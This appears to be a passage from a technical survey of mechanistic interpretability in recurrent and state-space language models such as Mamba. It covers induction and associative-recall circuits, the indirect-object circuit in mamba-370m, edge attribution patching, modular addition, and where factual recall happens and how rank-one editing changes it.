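The broad sense of induction is less useful for predicting the effect of an intervention, because where the pair is stored matters more than whether the mechanism counts as induction. In the transformer, changing the residual stream at 3 between the two layers can remove the link between C and 3. In a typical two-layer Mamba, the same change has no effect because the first layer has already stored the pair in its state.

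"Direct retrieval" has also become a weaker claim, because for Mamba it turned out to mean that both stages take place within one layer. DeltaNet and Hyena may do the same, but Arora and colleagues looked inside only Mamba's layers.

The two-layer version isn't necessarily more robust, either. Arora and colleagues trained new models on 80% of the possible query-answer combinations in a Treecall grammar and tested them on the rest. At a width of 256, attention's accuracy was 95.6% on familiar combinations and 68.1% on new ones. Mamba also generalized to some extent, but less well than attention. H3, which does not use induction between layers, often beat Mamba on the new combinations despite its poor accuracy on familiar ones. The mechanisms were largely the same on familiar and new combinations, so the location of the bound pair doesn't explain how well a model generalizes.

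### Gathering and aggregating in pretrained models

Small models trained on a single task may not resemble language models trained on ordinary text. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied recall in three of the latter:

- Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer;
- Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate that transformer;
- Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses the original Mamba architecture.

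The main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The model has to answer with a letter, so it must connect the content of the right option with its letter. That makes MMLU partly a recall task, although researchers often treat it as a test of knowledge.

Bick and colleagues removed layers one at a time from the end of each model. Scores on tests of factual knowledge and common sense fell gradually, while MMLU accuracy held up until they removed one particular layer, then collapsed. In the smallest version of each model that still did well, both of the last two layers were essential. Within those layers, performance depended on a few heads, or in Falcon-Mamba on a few of the 8,192 channels per layer.

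A gather head performs the binding described above by collecting the content of each answer option at the option's last token, usually a line break. An aggregate head in a later layer then performs the lookup by combining these summaries at the position where the model must answer, giving most weight to the correct option.

The next table shows the MMLU accuracy of these shortened models after Bick and colleagues removed all other heads from the last two layers. Random guessing gives 25%.

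| Model | Gather and aggregate heads kept | Only aggregate kept | Only gather kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

Llama needed one gather head and one aggregate head, Llamba one gather head and two aggregate heads, and Falcon-Mamba four channels of each kind. Scores on the knowledge tests stayed between 37% and 39%, so removing them did not cause general damage to the models.

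When either kind is missing, Llama's accuracy falls to near chance, but the two recurrent models stay 10 to 17 points above chance, although Bick and colleagues describe all three as near-random. If each stage were useless without the other, removing one would do as much harm as removing both. Earlier layers of the recurrent models may already have gathered some of the content, or some layers may perform both stages at once, as in Arora and colleagues' small Mamba models.

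A second test supports the two-stage account more directly. Bick and colleagues masked the implicit attention matrices so that gather heads could use only tokens within the same option, and aggregate heads could use only the last token of each option. They report that the masked models were as accurate as the unmodified ones.

The Llamba results are weaker evidence than the Falcon-Mamba results that recurrent models develop this mechanism independently. Llamba was trained to imitate Llama, and its key heads are in the same layers as Llama's, 16 and 17. Falcon-Mamba's key channels are in layers 35 and 36 of 64.

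Recurrent models also spread retrieval over more heads. Bick and colleagues ranked the heads of the complete models by their importance for looking up words in a list of entries such as "scallops:84", and then disabled the top 30. Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 68.1% to 38.7%, but Llamba's fell only from 60.7% to 58.1%. The researchers attribute this to redundancy among many weak heads. But Llamba's perplexity on Lambada still rose from 4.1 to 7.4, nearly as much as Llama's, which rose from 3.4 to 7.3.

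The implicit attention patterns may explain why the recurrent heads are weaker. In Llama, gather and aggregate heads both concentrate on the correct tokens. In the Mamba models, gather heads also take in tokens from outside the option, and aggregate heads give weight to the neighbours of the option's last token.

Bick and colleagues noted that their findings seemed to contradict those of Arora and colleagues, who had reported direct retrieval in state-space models. They attributed this to the difference between small models on artificial tasks and pretrained models on natural ones. The later discovery of binding in the convolution resolves much of the conflict. Some difference remains because an answer option is often longer than four tokens. A single convolution can't gather all of an option that long, so the recurrence must do part of the binding, as it did in the Treecall models without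 convolutions.

### The induction circuit in Mamba-130M

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) traced a complete induction circuit in the pretrained model Mamba-130M and compared it with the known circuit in transformers, using Pythia-160M as the reference. The prompts were random tokens in which a pair A B appeared once and A appeared again at the end, so that B was the expected continuation.

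They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which a change can reach the output only along chosen routes while everything else keeps its original value. They measured the effect on the logit of B, the score that the model turns into a probability. They worked backwards from the answer in three steps, with 128 prompts per condition and gaps of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As.

Wang and colleagues first replaced the recurrent state just before the second A, one layer at a time, with the state from a prompt that had another token in place of B. In layer 17 of 24 (counting from 0), this lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2. The next largest drop was in layer 20, at 0.7 to 2.0. They call the other layers mostly irrelevant, although layer 12 also had an effect of about 2 at the two longest gaps.

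To find out where layer 17 had written this information, the researchers next replaced the convolution's output one token at a time. Replacing it at the token after B lowered the logit by 9.1 to 16.8, while replacing it at B itself hardly changed the logit.

Finally, Wang and colleagues replaced the inputs to that convolution. Changing B at its position lowered the logit by 9.1 to 15.2, and changing A at its position lowered it by 8.3 to 11.4. The convolution at the token after B therefore combines A and B, the state of layer 17 stores the pair, and the model retrieves it at the second A. Because the experiment varied both the key and the value, it also fills the first of the two gaps in Arora and colleagues' evidence, at least for this model.

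Both groups found that Mamba binds a pair one token late. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif and say they don't know its purpose. The architecture does not require it, because the filter at B already covers both A and B. It appears both in small models trained on artificial strings and in a model trained on ordinary text, so it is unlikely to be specific to one training set. Wang and colleagues also saw it in a task with people's names.

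Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. The two stages match closely, but Mamba performs both in layer 17, while a transformer needs two layers. The patching data cover only Mamba, so the comparison is qualitative, as they acknowledge. Random tokens isolate the circuit well but don't show how much the model relies on it in normal text, where word meanings also help predict what comes next.

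### Is the architecture or the training at fault?

When a recurrent model fails at associative recall, the architecture may be unable to do the task, or training may have failed to find a solution that exists. Some of Arora and colleagues' results suggest a training failure. DeltaNet gave the correct answer a probability of 85.3% at a width of 64 but only 55.5% at 128, although the wider model has more room to store pairs. Two-layer Mamba did worse than one-layer Mamba, even though it could in principle leave its second layer unused.

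Okpekpe and Orvieto tested this systematically in more than 3,000 training runs. In their version of the task, the model must recall several values per string, with 4 to 64 pairs in 64 to 512 tokens. Attention did well over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena had near-zero accuracy at most learning rates and almost perfect accuracy within a narrow range. Simran Arora and colleagues had argued in *Zoology* (2023) that recurrent models need a width close to the length of the text to solve the task. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that the learning rates tried in that study could miss the narrow range. With a finer search, Mamba handled texts much longer than its width.

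Tuning the learning rate did not remove every difference between the models. On strings of 256 tokens with 16 pairs, a one-layer Mamba needed a width of 64, while a one-layer Hyena needed 1,024. Hyena's limitation therefore looks more like a property of the architecture, or at least one that a better learning rate doesn't fix.

The two families also benefit from different kinds of growth. One-layer attention recalled about one pair on average however wide it was, while the smallest two-layer version solved the hardest setting. Recurrent models improved with width, which enlarges the state of each layer. A copying test with Mamba gave the same result:

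| Layers | Width | Parameters | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

With the same number of state entries per channel, the 24-layer model has about 45% more state in total than the wide 12-layer model but copies far worse, so total state size can't explain the difference. The size of each layer's state may matter more, which would fit a mechanism that binds and retrieves within a single layer. But deeper models may also be harder to train, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

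*State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) proves that state-space layers combined with feed-forward layers can solve associative recall with a parameter count that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The copying bound of Jelassi and colleagues still applies, but these models fail well before they reach it.

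Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that decay makes recall hard to learn. The retention factors that shrink a token's influence on later outputs also shrink the training signal that travels back to it. At a retention factor of 0.9, less than 0.003% of that signal is left after 100 tokens. In their tests, Mamba-2 was only slightly less sensitive to the learning rate than Mamba, while DeltaNet, which has no decay, was about as robust as attention. However, DeltaNet also differs from Mamba in ways other than decay.

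They take the point about rapid decay from *Mimetic initialization helps state space models learn to recall* (Trockman et al., 2024). If better initial weights are enough for the same architecture to learn recall, the earlier failures can't be due to a limit on what the architecture can represent. Boesch and Wee's success with varied distances during training supports the same conclusion.

In transformers with two or more layers, a sudden drop in the training loss often accompanies the formation of induction heads. Okpekpe and Orvieto saw a similar bump in the loss curves of one-layer Mamba, which learned the task, and one-layer attention, which never did. The bump therefore can't serve as evidence of a working circuit. Despite the similar bump, their abstract describes the recurrent models' learning as unlike the formation of induction heads.

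The studies disagree most about whether Mamba needs its short convolution for recall. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer Mamba recalled 99% of values with the convolution and 98% without it. Arora and colleagues' Mamba models could not learn recall without it, and Boesch and Wee's Mamba-2 did poorly without it even after tuning. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained for 50 passes through the data, against 16 for Arora and colleagues, and asked several questions per string, which gives the model more to learn from. They also searched learning rates more finely and included much wider models.

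Conversely, Okpekpe and Orvieto raised the accuracy of one-layer attention from 2% to 99% by adding a convolution. Applying it to the keys alone was enough, as one would expect, because the key at 3 then also contains C. Applying it to the queries alone had no effect. Applying it to the values alone also gave 99%, which is harder to explain because the value at 3 would contain both C and 3, but the attention weights would have no obvious way to single out that position.

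Mamba's 98% accuracy without a convolution is similarly hard to explain. A single layer without a convolution writes an update at 3 that does not depend on the C before it. Within the recurrence, the two tokens interact only through the retention factor at 3, which shrinks what C left in the state. The next feed-forward block might be able to recover the pairing from such traces, but that mechanism would be very different from storing 3 under C. Okpekpe and Orvieto measured accuracy and did not trace the circuit, so their result shows that the convolution is not always necessary but does not show what replaces it.

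## The circuit for identifying an indirect object

Induction on random tokens needs only one lookup. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied a task with more steps, in what they describe as the first work to focus on finding circuits in Mamba. A typical prompt is "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office ...". The next word should be "Lucas", the indirect object of "gave". To predict this, the model has to find the name that appears only once.

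### What counts as a circuit

The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues study GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer. They treat a model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a part of this graph responsible for a particular behaviour. To run a circuit by itself, they replace the output of every node outside it with that node's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar.

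Let F(C) be the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names when only circuit C runs normally, and let M be the whole model. They test a circuit in three ways:

- It is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so that the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- It is complete if |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of its nodes, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
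- It is minimal if, for every node v, there is some set K such that removing v as well as K changes F noticeably.

Completeness matters because models can have redundant components. If either of two parallel routes is enough to produce the answer, a circuit containing only one of them is fully faithful. But when that route is removed from both, the model still produces the answer and the circuit no longer does.

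GPT-2 small solves a version with two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Other heads carry this signal to the last token, where they steer the attention of name mover heads away from John, and the name mover heads then copy Mary to the output. The circuit has 26 heads and reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

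The circuit did less well on completeness. Wang, Variengien and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets K and found cases in which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09. They also found that knocking out all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backups was at least as faithful as the full one, so testing faithfulness alone would not have revealed that the backups were missing.

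### Layer 39 as a bottleneck

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso chose mamba-370m because it was the smallest Mamba model that did the task well, with about 96% accuracy. They used three names because they found the two-name version too simple and its results misleading. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) later found differences between the two versions in transformers too. In one set of tests, circuits found with two-name prompts had a faithfulness score of 0.94 on two-name prompts but only 0.77 on three-name prompts. Circuits found with three-name prompts scored 0.95 and 1.06, respectively.

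Each experiment on Mamba pairs a prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer. In three of the five kinds of corruption, a new name replaces the answer, which may come first, second or third in the list. In the other two, one name in the second clause changes, which makes a different person the answer. The measure, normalized logit difference, works like the indirect effect in the Michael Jordan example, but uses the difference between the two answers' logits instead of a probability. It is 1 if the model behaves as it does on the original prompt and 0 if it behaves as it does on the corrupted one.

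Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first patched the input to one layer at one token at a time. Of the 48 layers, layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. The same two stood out when the researchers set whole layers' outputs to zero. By repeatedly removing the least important remaining layer, they could remove about half of the layers with little loss of accuracy.

A layer can be essential because it moves information between tokens or because it transforms each token in place. To find the layers that move information, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso gave every layer's convolution, and therefore its recurrence, input from the corrupted prompt. They restored whichever layer improved accuracy most, and repeated this until accuracy reached about 90%. They ran the search separately for each combination of template and corruption.

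Layer 39 was always the first layer restored, and layers 39 and 15 were in every final set. Layer 0 was in only 18% of those sets, so on this task it mostly processes each token at its own position.

The search has two limits. It blocks only information that differs between the two prompts, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge, so information common to both can still move. It also adds one layer at a time, so it can miss two layers that help only in combination.

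### Names enter the state one token late

Similarity plots suggested that layer 39 stores each name at the token after it. An earlier layer might already have moved the name there in the residual stream, or layer 39's own convolution might do it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested these explanations by patching each part of the convolution separately. In "Lucas and Lauren", the filter at "and" combines "and" with the two tokens before it. The part for the preceding token carried the name "Lucas", so the convolution in layer 39 makes the shift. If an earlier layer had moved the name, the part for the current token would have carried it.

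When a name spanned several tokens, the plots showed the mark one position after its first token. They also showed similar marks for entities other than people. These observations have not been tested causally. The reason for the shift is unknown, as it is for the induction circuit.

### Swapping one name for another

To test how layer 39 represents names, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso recorded the input to its recurrence one token after each name. They averaged these vectors separately for each name in each of the five name positions, with 50 to 100 examples per average. To turn Lucas into Mary in the second position, for instance, they changed the input x to

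x′ = x − mean(Lucas, 2) + mean(Mary, 2)

In more than 95% of cases, the new name then had a higher logit than the original. Replacing x with the average for the new name also worked, but less well, perhaps because it discards the other information in x. The score compares only these two names, so it doesn't show whether the new one became the model's top prediction.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that layer 39 represents names linearly, meaning each name contributes roughly the same vector regardless of the rest of the prompt. The experiment shows this only for the input to the recurrence, not for the recurrent state. Changing that input can also change the step size, which affects how strongly the layer writes.

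Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable. Either the circuit does not record the order of the names, or other parts of the model correct a wrong position. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Averages from the fourth and fifth positions, where names appear for the second time, were much less compatible with those from the first three.

A difference between first and second mentions could let the model identify the name that appears only once. If layer 39 added a name to its state at the first mention and subtracted it at the second, Isaac + Lucas + Lauren − Lauren − Isaac would leave Lucas. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not test for this cancellation, and the model may use another method.

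Something before layer 39 has to mark the second mentions. They argue that layer 39's convolution can't do this alone, because it reaches back only two tokens and so can't get from the token just after the fifth name to the full stop. The problem is even clearer in their template "When …, … and … arrived at the …, … and … gave". The second and fourth names both have a comma before them and "and" after them, so the filter covers the same surroundings for both. Layer 15 is an obvious candidate for the earlier step, but they left the movement of information before layer 39 to future work. This is the largest gap in the account, because recognizing the repeated names is the central step in the task.

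The last step is clearer. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched layer 39's output at one token at a time, only the last token mattered. Patching the recurrent state showed that the model uses the stored information up to that token. Layer 39 therefore plays a similar role to GPT-2's name movers, which also bring the answer to the last position.

### Edge attribution patching

These experiments mostly treat layers one at a time, but a circuit also includes the edges between components. With the embedding, 48 layers and the final output as nodes, the graph has 1,225 possible edges. Counting them separately at each of the 20 tokens in a typical prompt gives 24,500. Testing each edge would require a separate run of the model.

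Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients. Patching the edge from layer i to layer j means replacing layer i's output o_i with its corrupted value o_i′, but only in the input to layer j:

r_j′ = r_j − o_i + o_i′

The estimated effect is the change in that input multiplied by the gradient of the performance measure with respect to it:

score = (o_i′ − o_i) · gradient_j

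If corruption changes two numbers by 0.5 and −1, and their gradients are 2 and 0.3, the score is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 0.3 = 0.7. The score is accurate only if performance changes linearly with the input. To reduce the error, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the estimate over several partial patches between the original and corrupted values. They then ranked the edges and searched for the fewest top-ranked edges that gave at least 85% accuracy. These edges may not be the smallest possible circuit, because an edge's rank does not depend on which other edges remain.

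The standard method adds up an edge's scores over all tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's positional version keeps a separate score for each token, so it can show that an edge matters at "to" but not at "Lucas". It also prevents a positive effect at one token from cancelling a negative effect at another.

The resulting circuit supports the idea that layer 39 is a bottleneck. Almost every earlier layer sends it information at the name positions. At the last token, layer 39 sends its output to layers 43, 45, 46 and 47 and directly to the final output. Layers 41 to 47 receive no names from the embedding or from layer 0, so they apparently work on what earlier layers have gathered. How they decode the answer is unknown.

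The graph is much harder to read before layer 39. Several layers between 28 and 35 exchange information about particular names, in what Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call a complex circuit. The scores show which connections matter but not what information those connections carry, and they note that automated methods in general have this drawback.

The method also retained some outgoing connections from layer 39 at tokens other than the last. Removing them all lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest that these connections may be mostly spurious, or that backup behaviour may compensate for their removal. A completeness test like the one on GPT-2 could help decide between these explanations, but they measured only the circuit's own performance.

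To look inside the layers, they used ACDC, a slower method that works backwards from the output and tests each edge by patching it. The pruned circuit reached 88% accuracy on new prompts, and it again showed the convolution in layer 39 shifting names by one token.

### Later work on the Mamba circuit

Nobody appears to have fully replicated the study. The closest is a short experiment by Wang, Ge and colleagues on Mamba-130M. They gave the model prompts with two names and patched the convolution's output at every layer and position. The logit difference between the names changed only when they patched the token immediately after a name. This confirms the shift in a second model with a different patching method. But they describe the work as an early investigation, and they did not repeat the greedy search or the name swaps.

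Evidence for a similar bottleneck elsewhere is indirect, since it does not concern the indirect-object task. Induction in Mamba-130M depends mainly on layer 17 of 24, and *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* reports a bottleneck around layer 20 using other measures.

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a later study of a different behaviour in Mamba-2, the "state sink", reports that causal methods do not pick out a unique location for it. The circuit in mamba-370m may likewise be one of several that are sufficient for the task. Newer tools could miss the shift. *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, which traces a "hunger" feature in a four-layer Mamba, approximates the convolution as simple scaling at each token, which leaves out any movement between tokens.

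### Modular addition as a second case

On a mathematical task, researchers can compare a model's circuit with a known algorithm. In modular addition, the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7. *Progress measures for grokking* (2023) fully reverse-engineers small transformers trained on this task. The transformers turn each number a into an angle 2πka/p, where k is a frequency, and add the angles. Full turns make no difference to an angle, so adding the angles also takes the remainder.

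An informal experiment with a simplified Mamba-like network made much less progress. The network had to determine whether the sum of two numbers was divisible by a large prime. It showed grokking, in which a model first memorizes its training examples and generalizes only much later. During training, its gate activations became more synchronized across examples, and some patterns in them differed between even and odd sums. The experiment did not use interventions to test whether the network relied on these patterns, and the analysis did not recover an algorithm. The network also had only one state update step, far fewer than a real Mamba model. The task is also unbalanced. With a prime of 113, only one pair in 113 has a divisible sum, so a network that always answered "no" would be right more than 99% of the time.

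A more complete result comes from a different recurrent network. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a single-layer network with a state of 256 numbers on 30% of all pairs for p = 113. It solved the remaining pairs using the same angle method as the transformers. Its embeddings, states and output weights all relied on the same six frequencies. Rangamani then removed these frequencies from the output weights, one after another:

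| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87.3% |
| 4 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 0.885% (chance) |

The first two rows show why removing a single part can be misleading. Each frequency appears unnecessary when removed alone because the others are still enough to identify the answer. Rangamani also checked that the final state contained the cosine and sine of the summed angle, with a relative error below 2% at every frequency. Further training runs produced the same structure with six to eight frequencies.

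This network applies the nonlinear function tanh to its state at every step, while Mamba's state update is linear in the old state. The algorithm could still work in Mamba. Adding angles requires products of terms from the two inputs, because cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and a Mamba layer can form these products when its readout at the second number multiplies the information stored in the state from the first. The Mamba-like experiment examined only the gates, so it provides no evidence about whether the network learned to do this.

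## Where facts are recalled and how they can be edited

In factual recall, the model has to supply an answer from its weights. To complete "Michael Jordan professionally played", for example, it has to produce "basketball", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Finding the indirect object is recall from the text, since mamba-370m only has to choose among names already in the prompt.

Recalling a fact from the weights and reading one from the prompt can depend on different token positions. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) reports a patching experiment on Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid model with Gated DeltaNet layers, using seven items whose prompts stated the relevant fact. Patching the subject's name in the question restored none of the original answer at any layer, while patching the stated attribute restored all of it until the late layers. The subject's position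 matters much more when the fact comes from the weights.

Research on factual recall often mixes up three claims about a location in a model. The first is that a fact passes through it, so changing the activations there changes the answer. The second is that the fact is stored there, meaning the weights at that location map "Michael Jordan" to "basketball". The third is that the fact can be edited there, meaning a change to those weights makes the model give a new answer. Patching tests whether a fact passes through a location and editing tests whether it can be changed there, but neither is enough to show that the fact is stored there.

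### An early site and a late site

Sharma and colleagues patched Mamba-2.8b on 400 facts from six relations, such as a country's capital or a company's headquarters. They swapped subjects, as in the Jordan and Pelé example, whereas earlier work on GPT models had added random noise to the subject, which can put a model into states it never reaches on real text.

Restoring the residual stream had a large effect at two sites: the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the late layers. Patching the late site is bound to have a large effect, and patching the subject is bound to have some effect, since the two prompts differ only there. The informative result is that the subject's last token carries so much of the difference through so many layers. Up to about layer 46 of 64, only that token had a strong effect. After that, the effect at the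 prompt's last token jumped to 1. The division between the two sites was less sharp in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size.

Sharma and colleagues then restored the outputs of individual components:

| Output restored | Effect at the early site | Effect at the late site |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, whole layer | Strong | Strong |
| Mamba, recurrence | Weak | Strong |
| Mamba, gate | Weak | Weaker |
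| Transformer, MLP | Strong | Weak |
| Transformer, attention | Weak | Strong |

The recurrence resembles attention in this respect. The transformer's MLPs have a strong effect only at the early site, and no component of Mamba matches this pattern. The gate comes closest, but its effect is small.

A second experiment restored the residual stream at one token while keeping one component's outputs at that token at their corrupted values in all layers. When the stream was restored at the subject's last token in layers before about 27, corrupting the whole layer's output reduced the effect of restoration most, followed by corrupting the gate and then the recurrence. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the output projection W_o plays an especially large role. But the layer's output depends on both the recurrence and the gate, so blocking it also blocks their contributions.

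To isolate W_o, they subtracted the separate effects of the recurrence and the gate from the effect of the whole output, and a large effect remained at the early site. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the layer multiplies the recurrence's output by the gate. Suppose that in one channel both equal 1 in the corrupted run, while in the clean run the recurrence's output is 2 and the gate is 3. Their product is 1 in the corrupted run and 6 in the clean run. Restoring the recurrence alone adds 1, restoring the gate alone adds 2, and restoring both adds 5. The extra 2 comes from the multiplication and not from W_o, which is the same matrix in every run.

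### Rank-one editing

Rank-one model editing (ROME), a method that Meng and colleagues developed for GPT models in 2022, treats a weight matrix W as an associative memory that returns the value W k for a key k. To make a model name England as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron, ROME takes the matrix's input at the last token of "Emmanuel Macron" as the key k*. It then uses gradient descent to find an output v* that makes the model answer "England", while trying to limit unrelated changes. Finally, it adds a matrix Δ to W so that the key returns approximately v*. The simplest such matrix is

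Δ = (v* − W k*) k*ᵀ / (k* · k*)

This update is the delta rule at full strength, applied once to the permanent weights instead of at every token to the recurrent state. It is called "rank one" because Δ is an outer product of two vectors. As with the delta rule, overlapping keys interfere, so an edit about Macron can also change what the model recalls about people whose key vectors resemble his. ROME itself uses a slightly different direction from k* to reduce this interference.

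In a transformer, ROME edits the second matrix of an MLP. Mamba has no MLPs, so Sharma and colleagues tried three matrices in each layer: W_a, which feeds the convolution and recurrence; W_g, which produces the gate; and W_o. They used the first 2,000 examples of CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert, and scored each edit on three criteria:

- Efficacy requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one on the original prompt.
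- Generalization requires the same on paraphrases of that prompt.
- Specificity requires similar subjects to keep their correct answers, so that Joe Biden, for example, is still president of the United States.

The overall score is the harmonic mean, which penalizes a method that fails on any one criterion. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.54, while their ordinary average is 0.7. Efficacy is easy to meet because the new answer can be more probable than the old one without being the word the model would produce.

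Edits to any of the three matrices scored well over a range of early and middle layers. Patching had suggested W_g might be the best choice, because the gate's effect was concentrated at the subject's last token, as an MLP's is. The gate also does not feed the recurrence in its own layer. Edits to W_g inserted facts, but their efficacy and generalization dropped suddenly in some middle layers. Edits to W_a generalized poorly in early layers. Edits to W_o had the best overall scores and generalization, and were about as specific as the others.

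Sharma and colleagues point out that, at the subject's last token, the whole layer's output had a larger effect than the gate, which fits the success of editing W_o. The layer's equations suggest a further reason, though Sharma and colleagues did not test it. Editing W_o lets ROME choose the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Editing W_g can only rescale the recurrence's output, so a channel whose recurrence returns zero still contributes nothing. Editing W_a changes the input to the convolution, so the edit also affects the next three tokens and can change how much of its state the layer keeps.

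### Relations as linear maps

Patching shows where information about a subject is, but not how the model gets from "Michael Jordan" to his sport rather than his birthplace. One account of transformers, by Geva and colleagues, has two stages. Early and middle layers enrich the subject's vector with many attributes, and attention at the last token then extracts the one that the prompt asks for. Hernandez and colleagues found that a linear function can often approximate the extraction. For a subject vector s and one fixed relation, the output is roughly

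F(s) ≈ β J s + b

The Jacobian J contains the rate at which each number in the output changes with each number in s. The offset b is what is left over, and β is a scaling factor. Sharma and colleagues estimated J and b for Mamba by averaging over five examples per relation. They searched for the best β, rank for J and layer from which to take s. They measured faithfulness, the share of facts that the model still gets right when this function replaces its own computation.

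Faithfulness exceeded 50% for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and for 11 in Pythia. In both models, the approximation failed for relations with many possible answers. Relations with few answers are easier to guess correctly, which gives them an advantage on this measure, though the paper plots the guessing rate for comparison. The similar totals suggest that about the same amount of factual information is linearly readable in both architectures, though not necessarily for the same relations. For the other relations, the model may represent the attribute in a more complicated way or retrieve it only after the layer that supplied s.

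### Cutting the link between two tokens

Some of the evidence for the two-stage account comes from attention knockout, in which a researcher prevents one token from attending to another and checks whether the answer changes. In a transformer, this only requires setting the attention score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax.

Mamba's implicit attention matrix gives the exact contribution of the convolution's output at one token to the recurrence's output at another. Sharma and colleagues subtracted this contribution to block the first token from influencing the second, but the model could often still use information from the first token. The convolution had already copied some of that information to the next three positions, where it is hard to calculate how much to subtract because SiLU prevents an exact split between tokens.

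They used a blunter method instead. At a chosen token, they replaced the convolution's input with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This blocks the flow of information from that token to all later ones, and it also alters the recurrence's output at the token itself. They applied it to 700 facts, in windows of ten layers:

- Blocking all the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer most in the very early layers and in layers 43 to 48.
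- Blocking only the subject's last token had a marked effect around layers 20 and 21.
- Blocking the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the probability by up to 50% in early to middle layers.

Sharma and colleagues infer that the first layers combine the pieces of a name, that the model has identified the subject by about layer 20, and that layers 43 to 48 pass the retrieved information to later tokens. This would explain why edits to W_g and W_o become less effective after about layer 43, since by then much of the information would already have left the subject's position. But the method can't show that the information goes directly to the prompt's last token, because the method also affects every token in between.

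Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to individual links. They set the entry for a pair of tokens in the implicit attention matrix to zero, in windows of nine layers. In Mamba-2, where the recurrence is a form of linear attention, this operation has a more direct interpretation. They used 672 CounterFact prompts that all their models answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". These were the effects of cutting links to the prompt's last token:

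| Source of the link | Transformers | Original Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Clear drop in late-middle layers | Same | Same |
| Relation words | In GPT-2, large drop in very early layers | Drop in later layers, then a rise | Drop in later layers, then a rise |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Little effect |
| First token | Clear drop in nearly all models | Little effect | Little effect |

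The subject result appeared at every model size, at a depth consistent with layers 43 to 48 in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. Both studies therefore support the idea that subject information moves to the answer position fairly late in the network. If some of that information bypasses a cut link, a drop in probability still shows that the link mattered, but seeing no drop is weaker evidence that it didn't.

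When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself in the last nine layers of the original Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, regardless of its earlier value. They left explaining this rise to future work. It may have little to do with recalling facts, because the models already answered all these prompts correctly, and an intervention that made them more confident in their first choice would have the same effect.

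Endy and colleagues also cut links from the subject in only some channels, sorted by the learned part of their decay rate. Cutting links in the slowest-decaying third of channels had nearly the same effect as cutting them in every channel, while cutting them in the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect. This would be expected from the recurrence, although the sorting ignores the step size.

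The nine-layer window limits what these experiments can show. It covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models, where the effects were much stronger than in the larger ones. Smaller windows gave weaker effects but revealed short stretches of layers that mattered more. The method also shows that a link matters, but not what information it carries.

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* states that no single link between tokens can be removed in Gated DeltaNet, another type of recurrent layer, because it combines all past tokens into one state. In principle, though, the layer's equations give one weight for each pair of tokens, so a similar knockout should be possible. It would remove what a token wrote to the state but would not undo what that token erased.

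### Does left-to-right prediction cause the early site?

Sharma and colleagues speculate that left-to-right prediction itself leads models to recall facts at the end of the subject. A model that reads in order can't recognize "Michael Jordan" before it reaches "Jordan", and recognizing him is useful from then on. They expect the same pattern in future architectures that predict text from left to right.

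Mamba and Pythia fit this idea, since they reach similar results with different components. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) also found an early site at the entity and a late one at the last token in all the language models it tested. Two models that accept images had both sites even when a picture replaced the name. But all this evidence comes from models that predict text from left to right, so it can't show whether the reading order is responsible.

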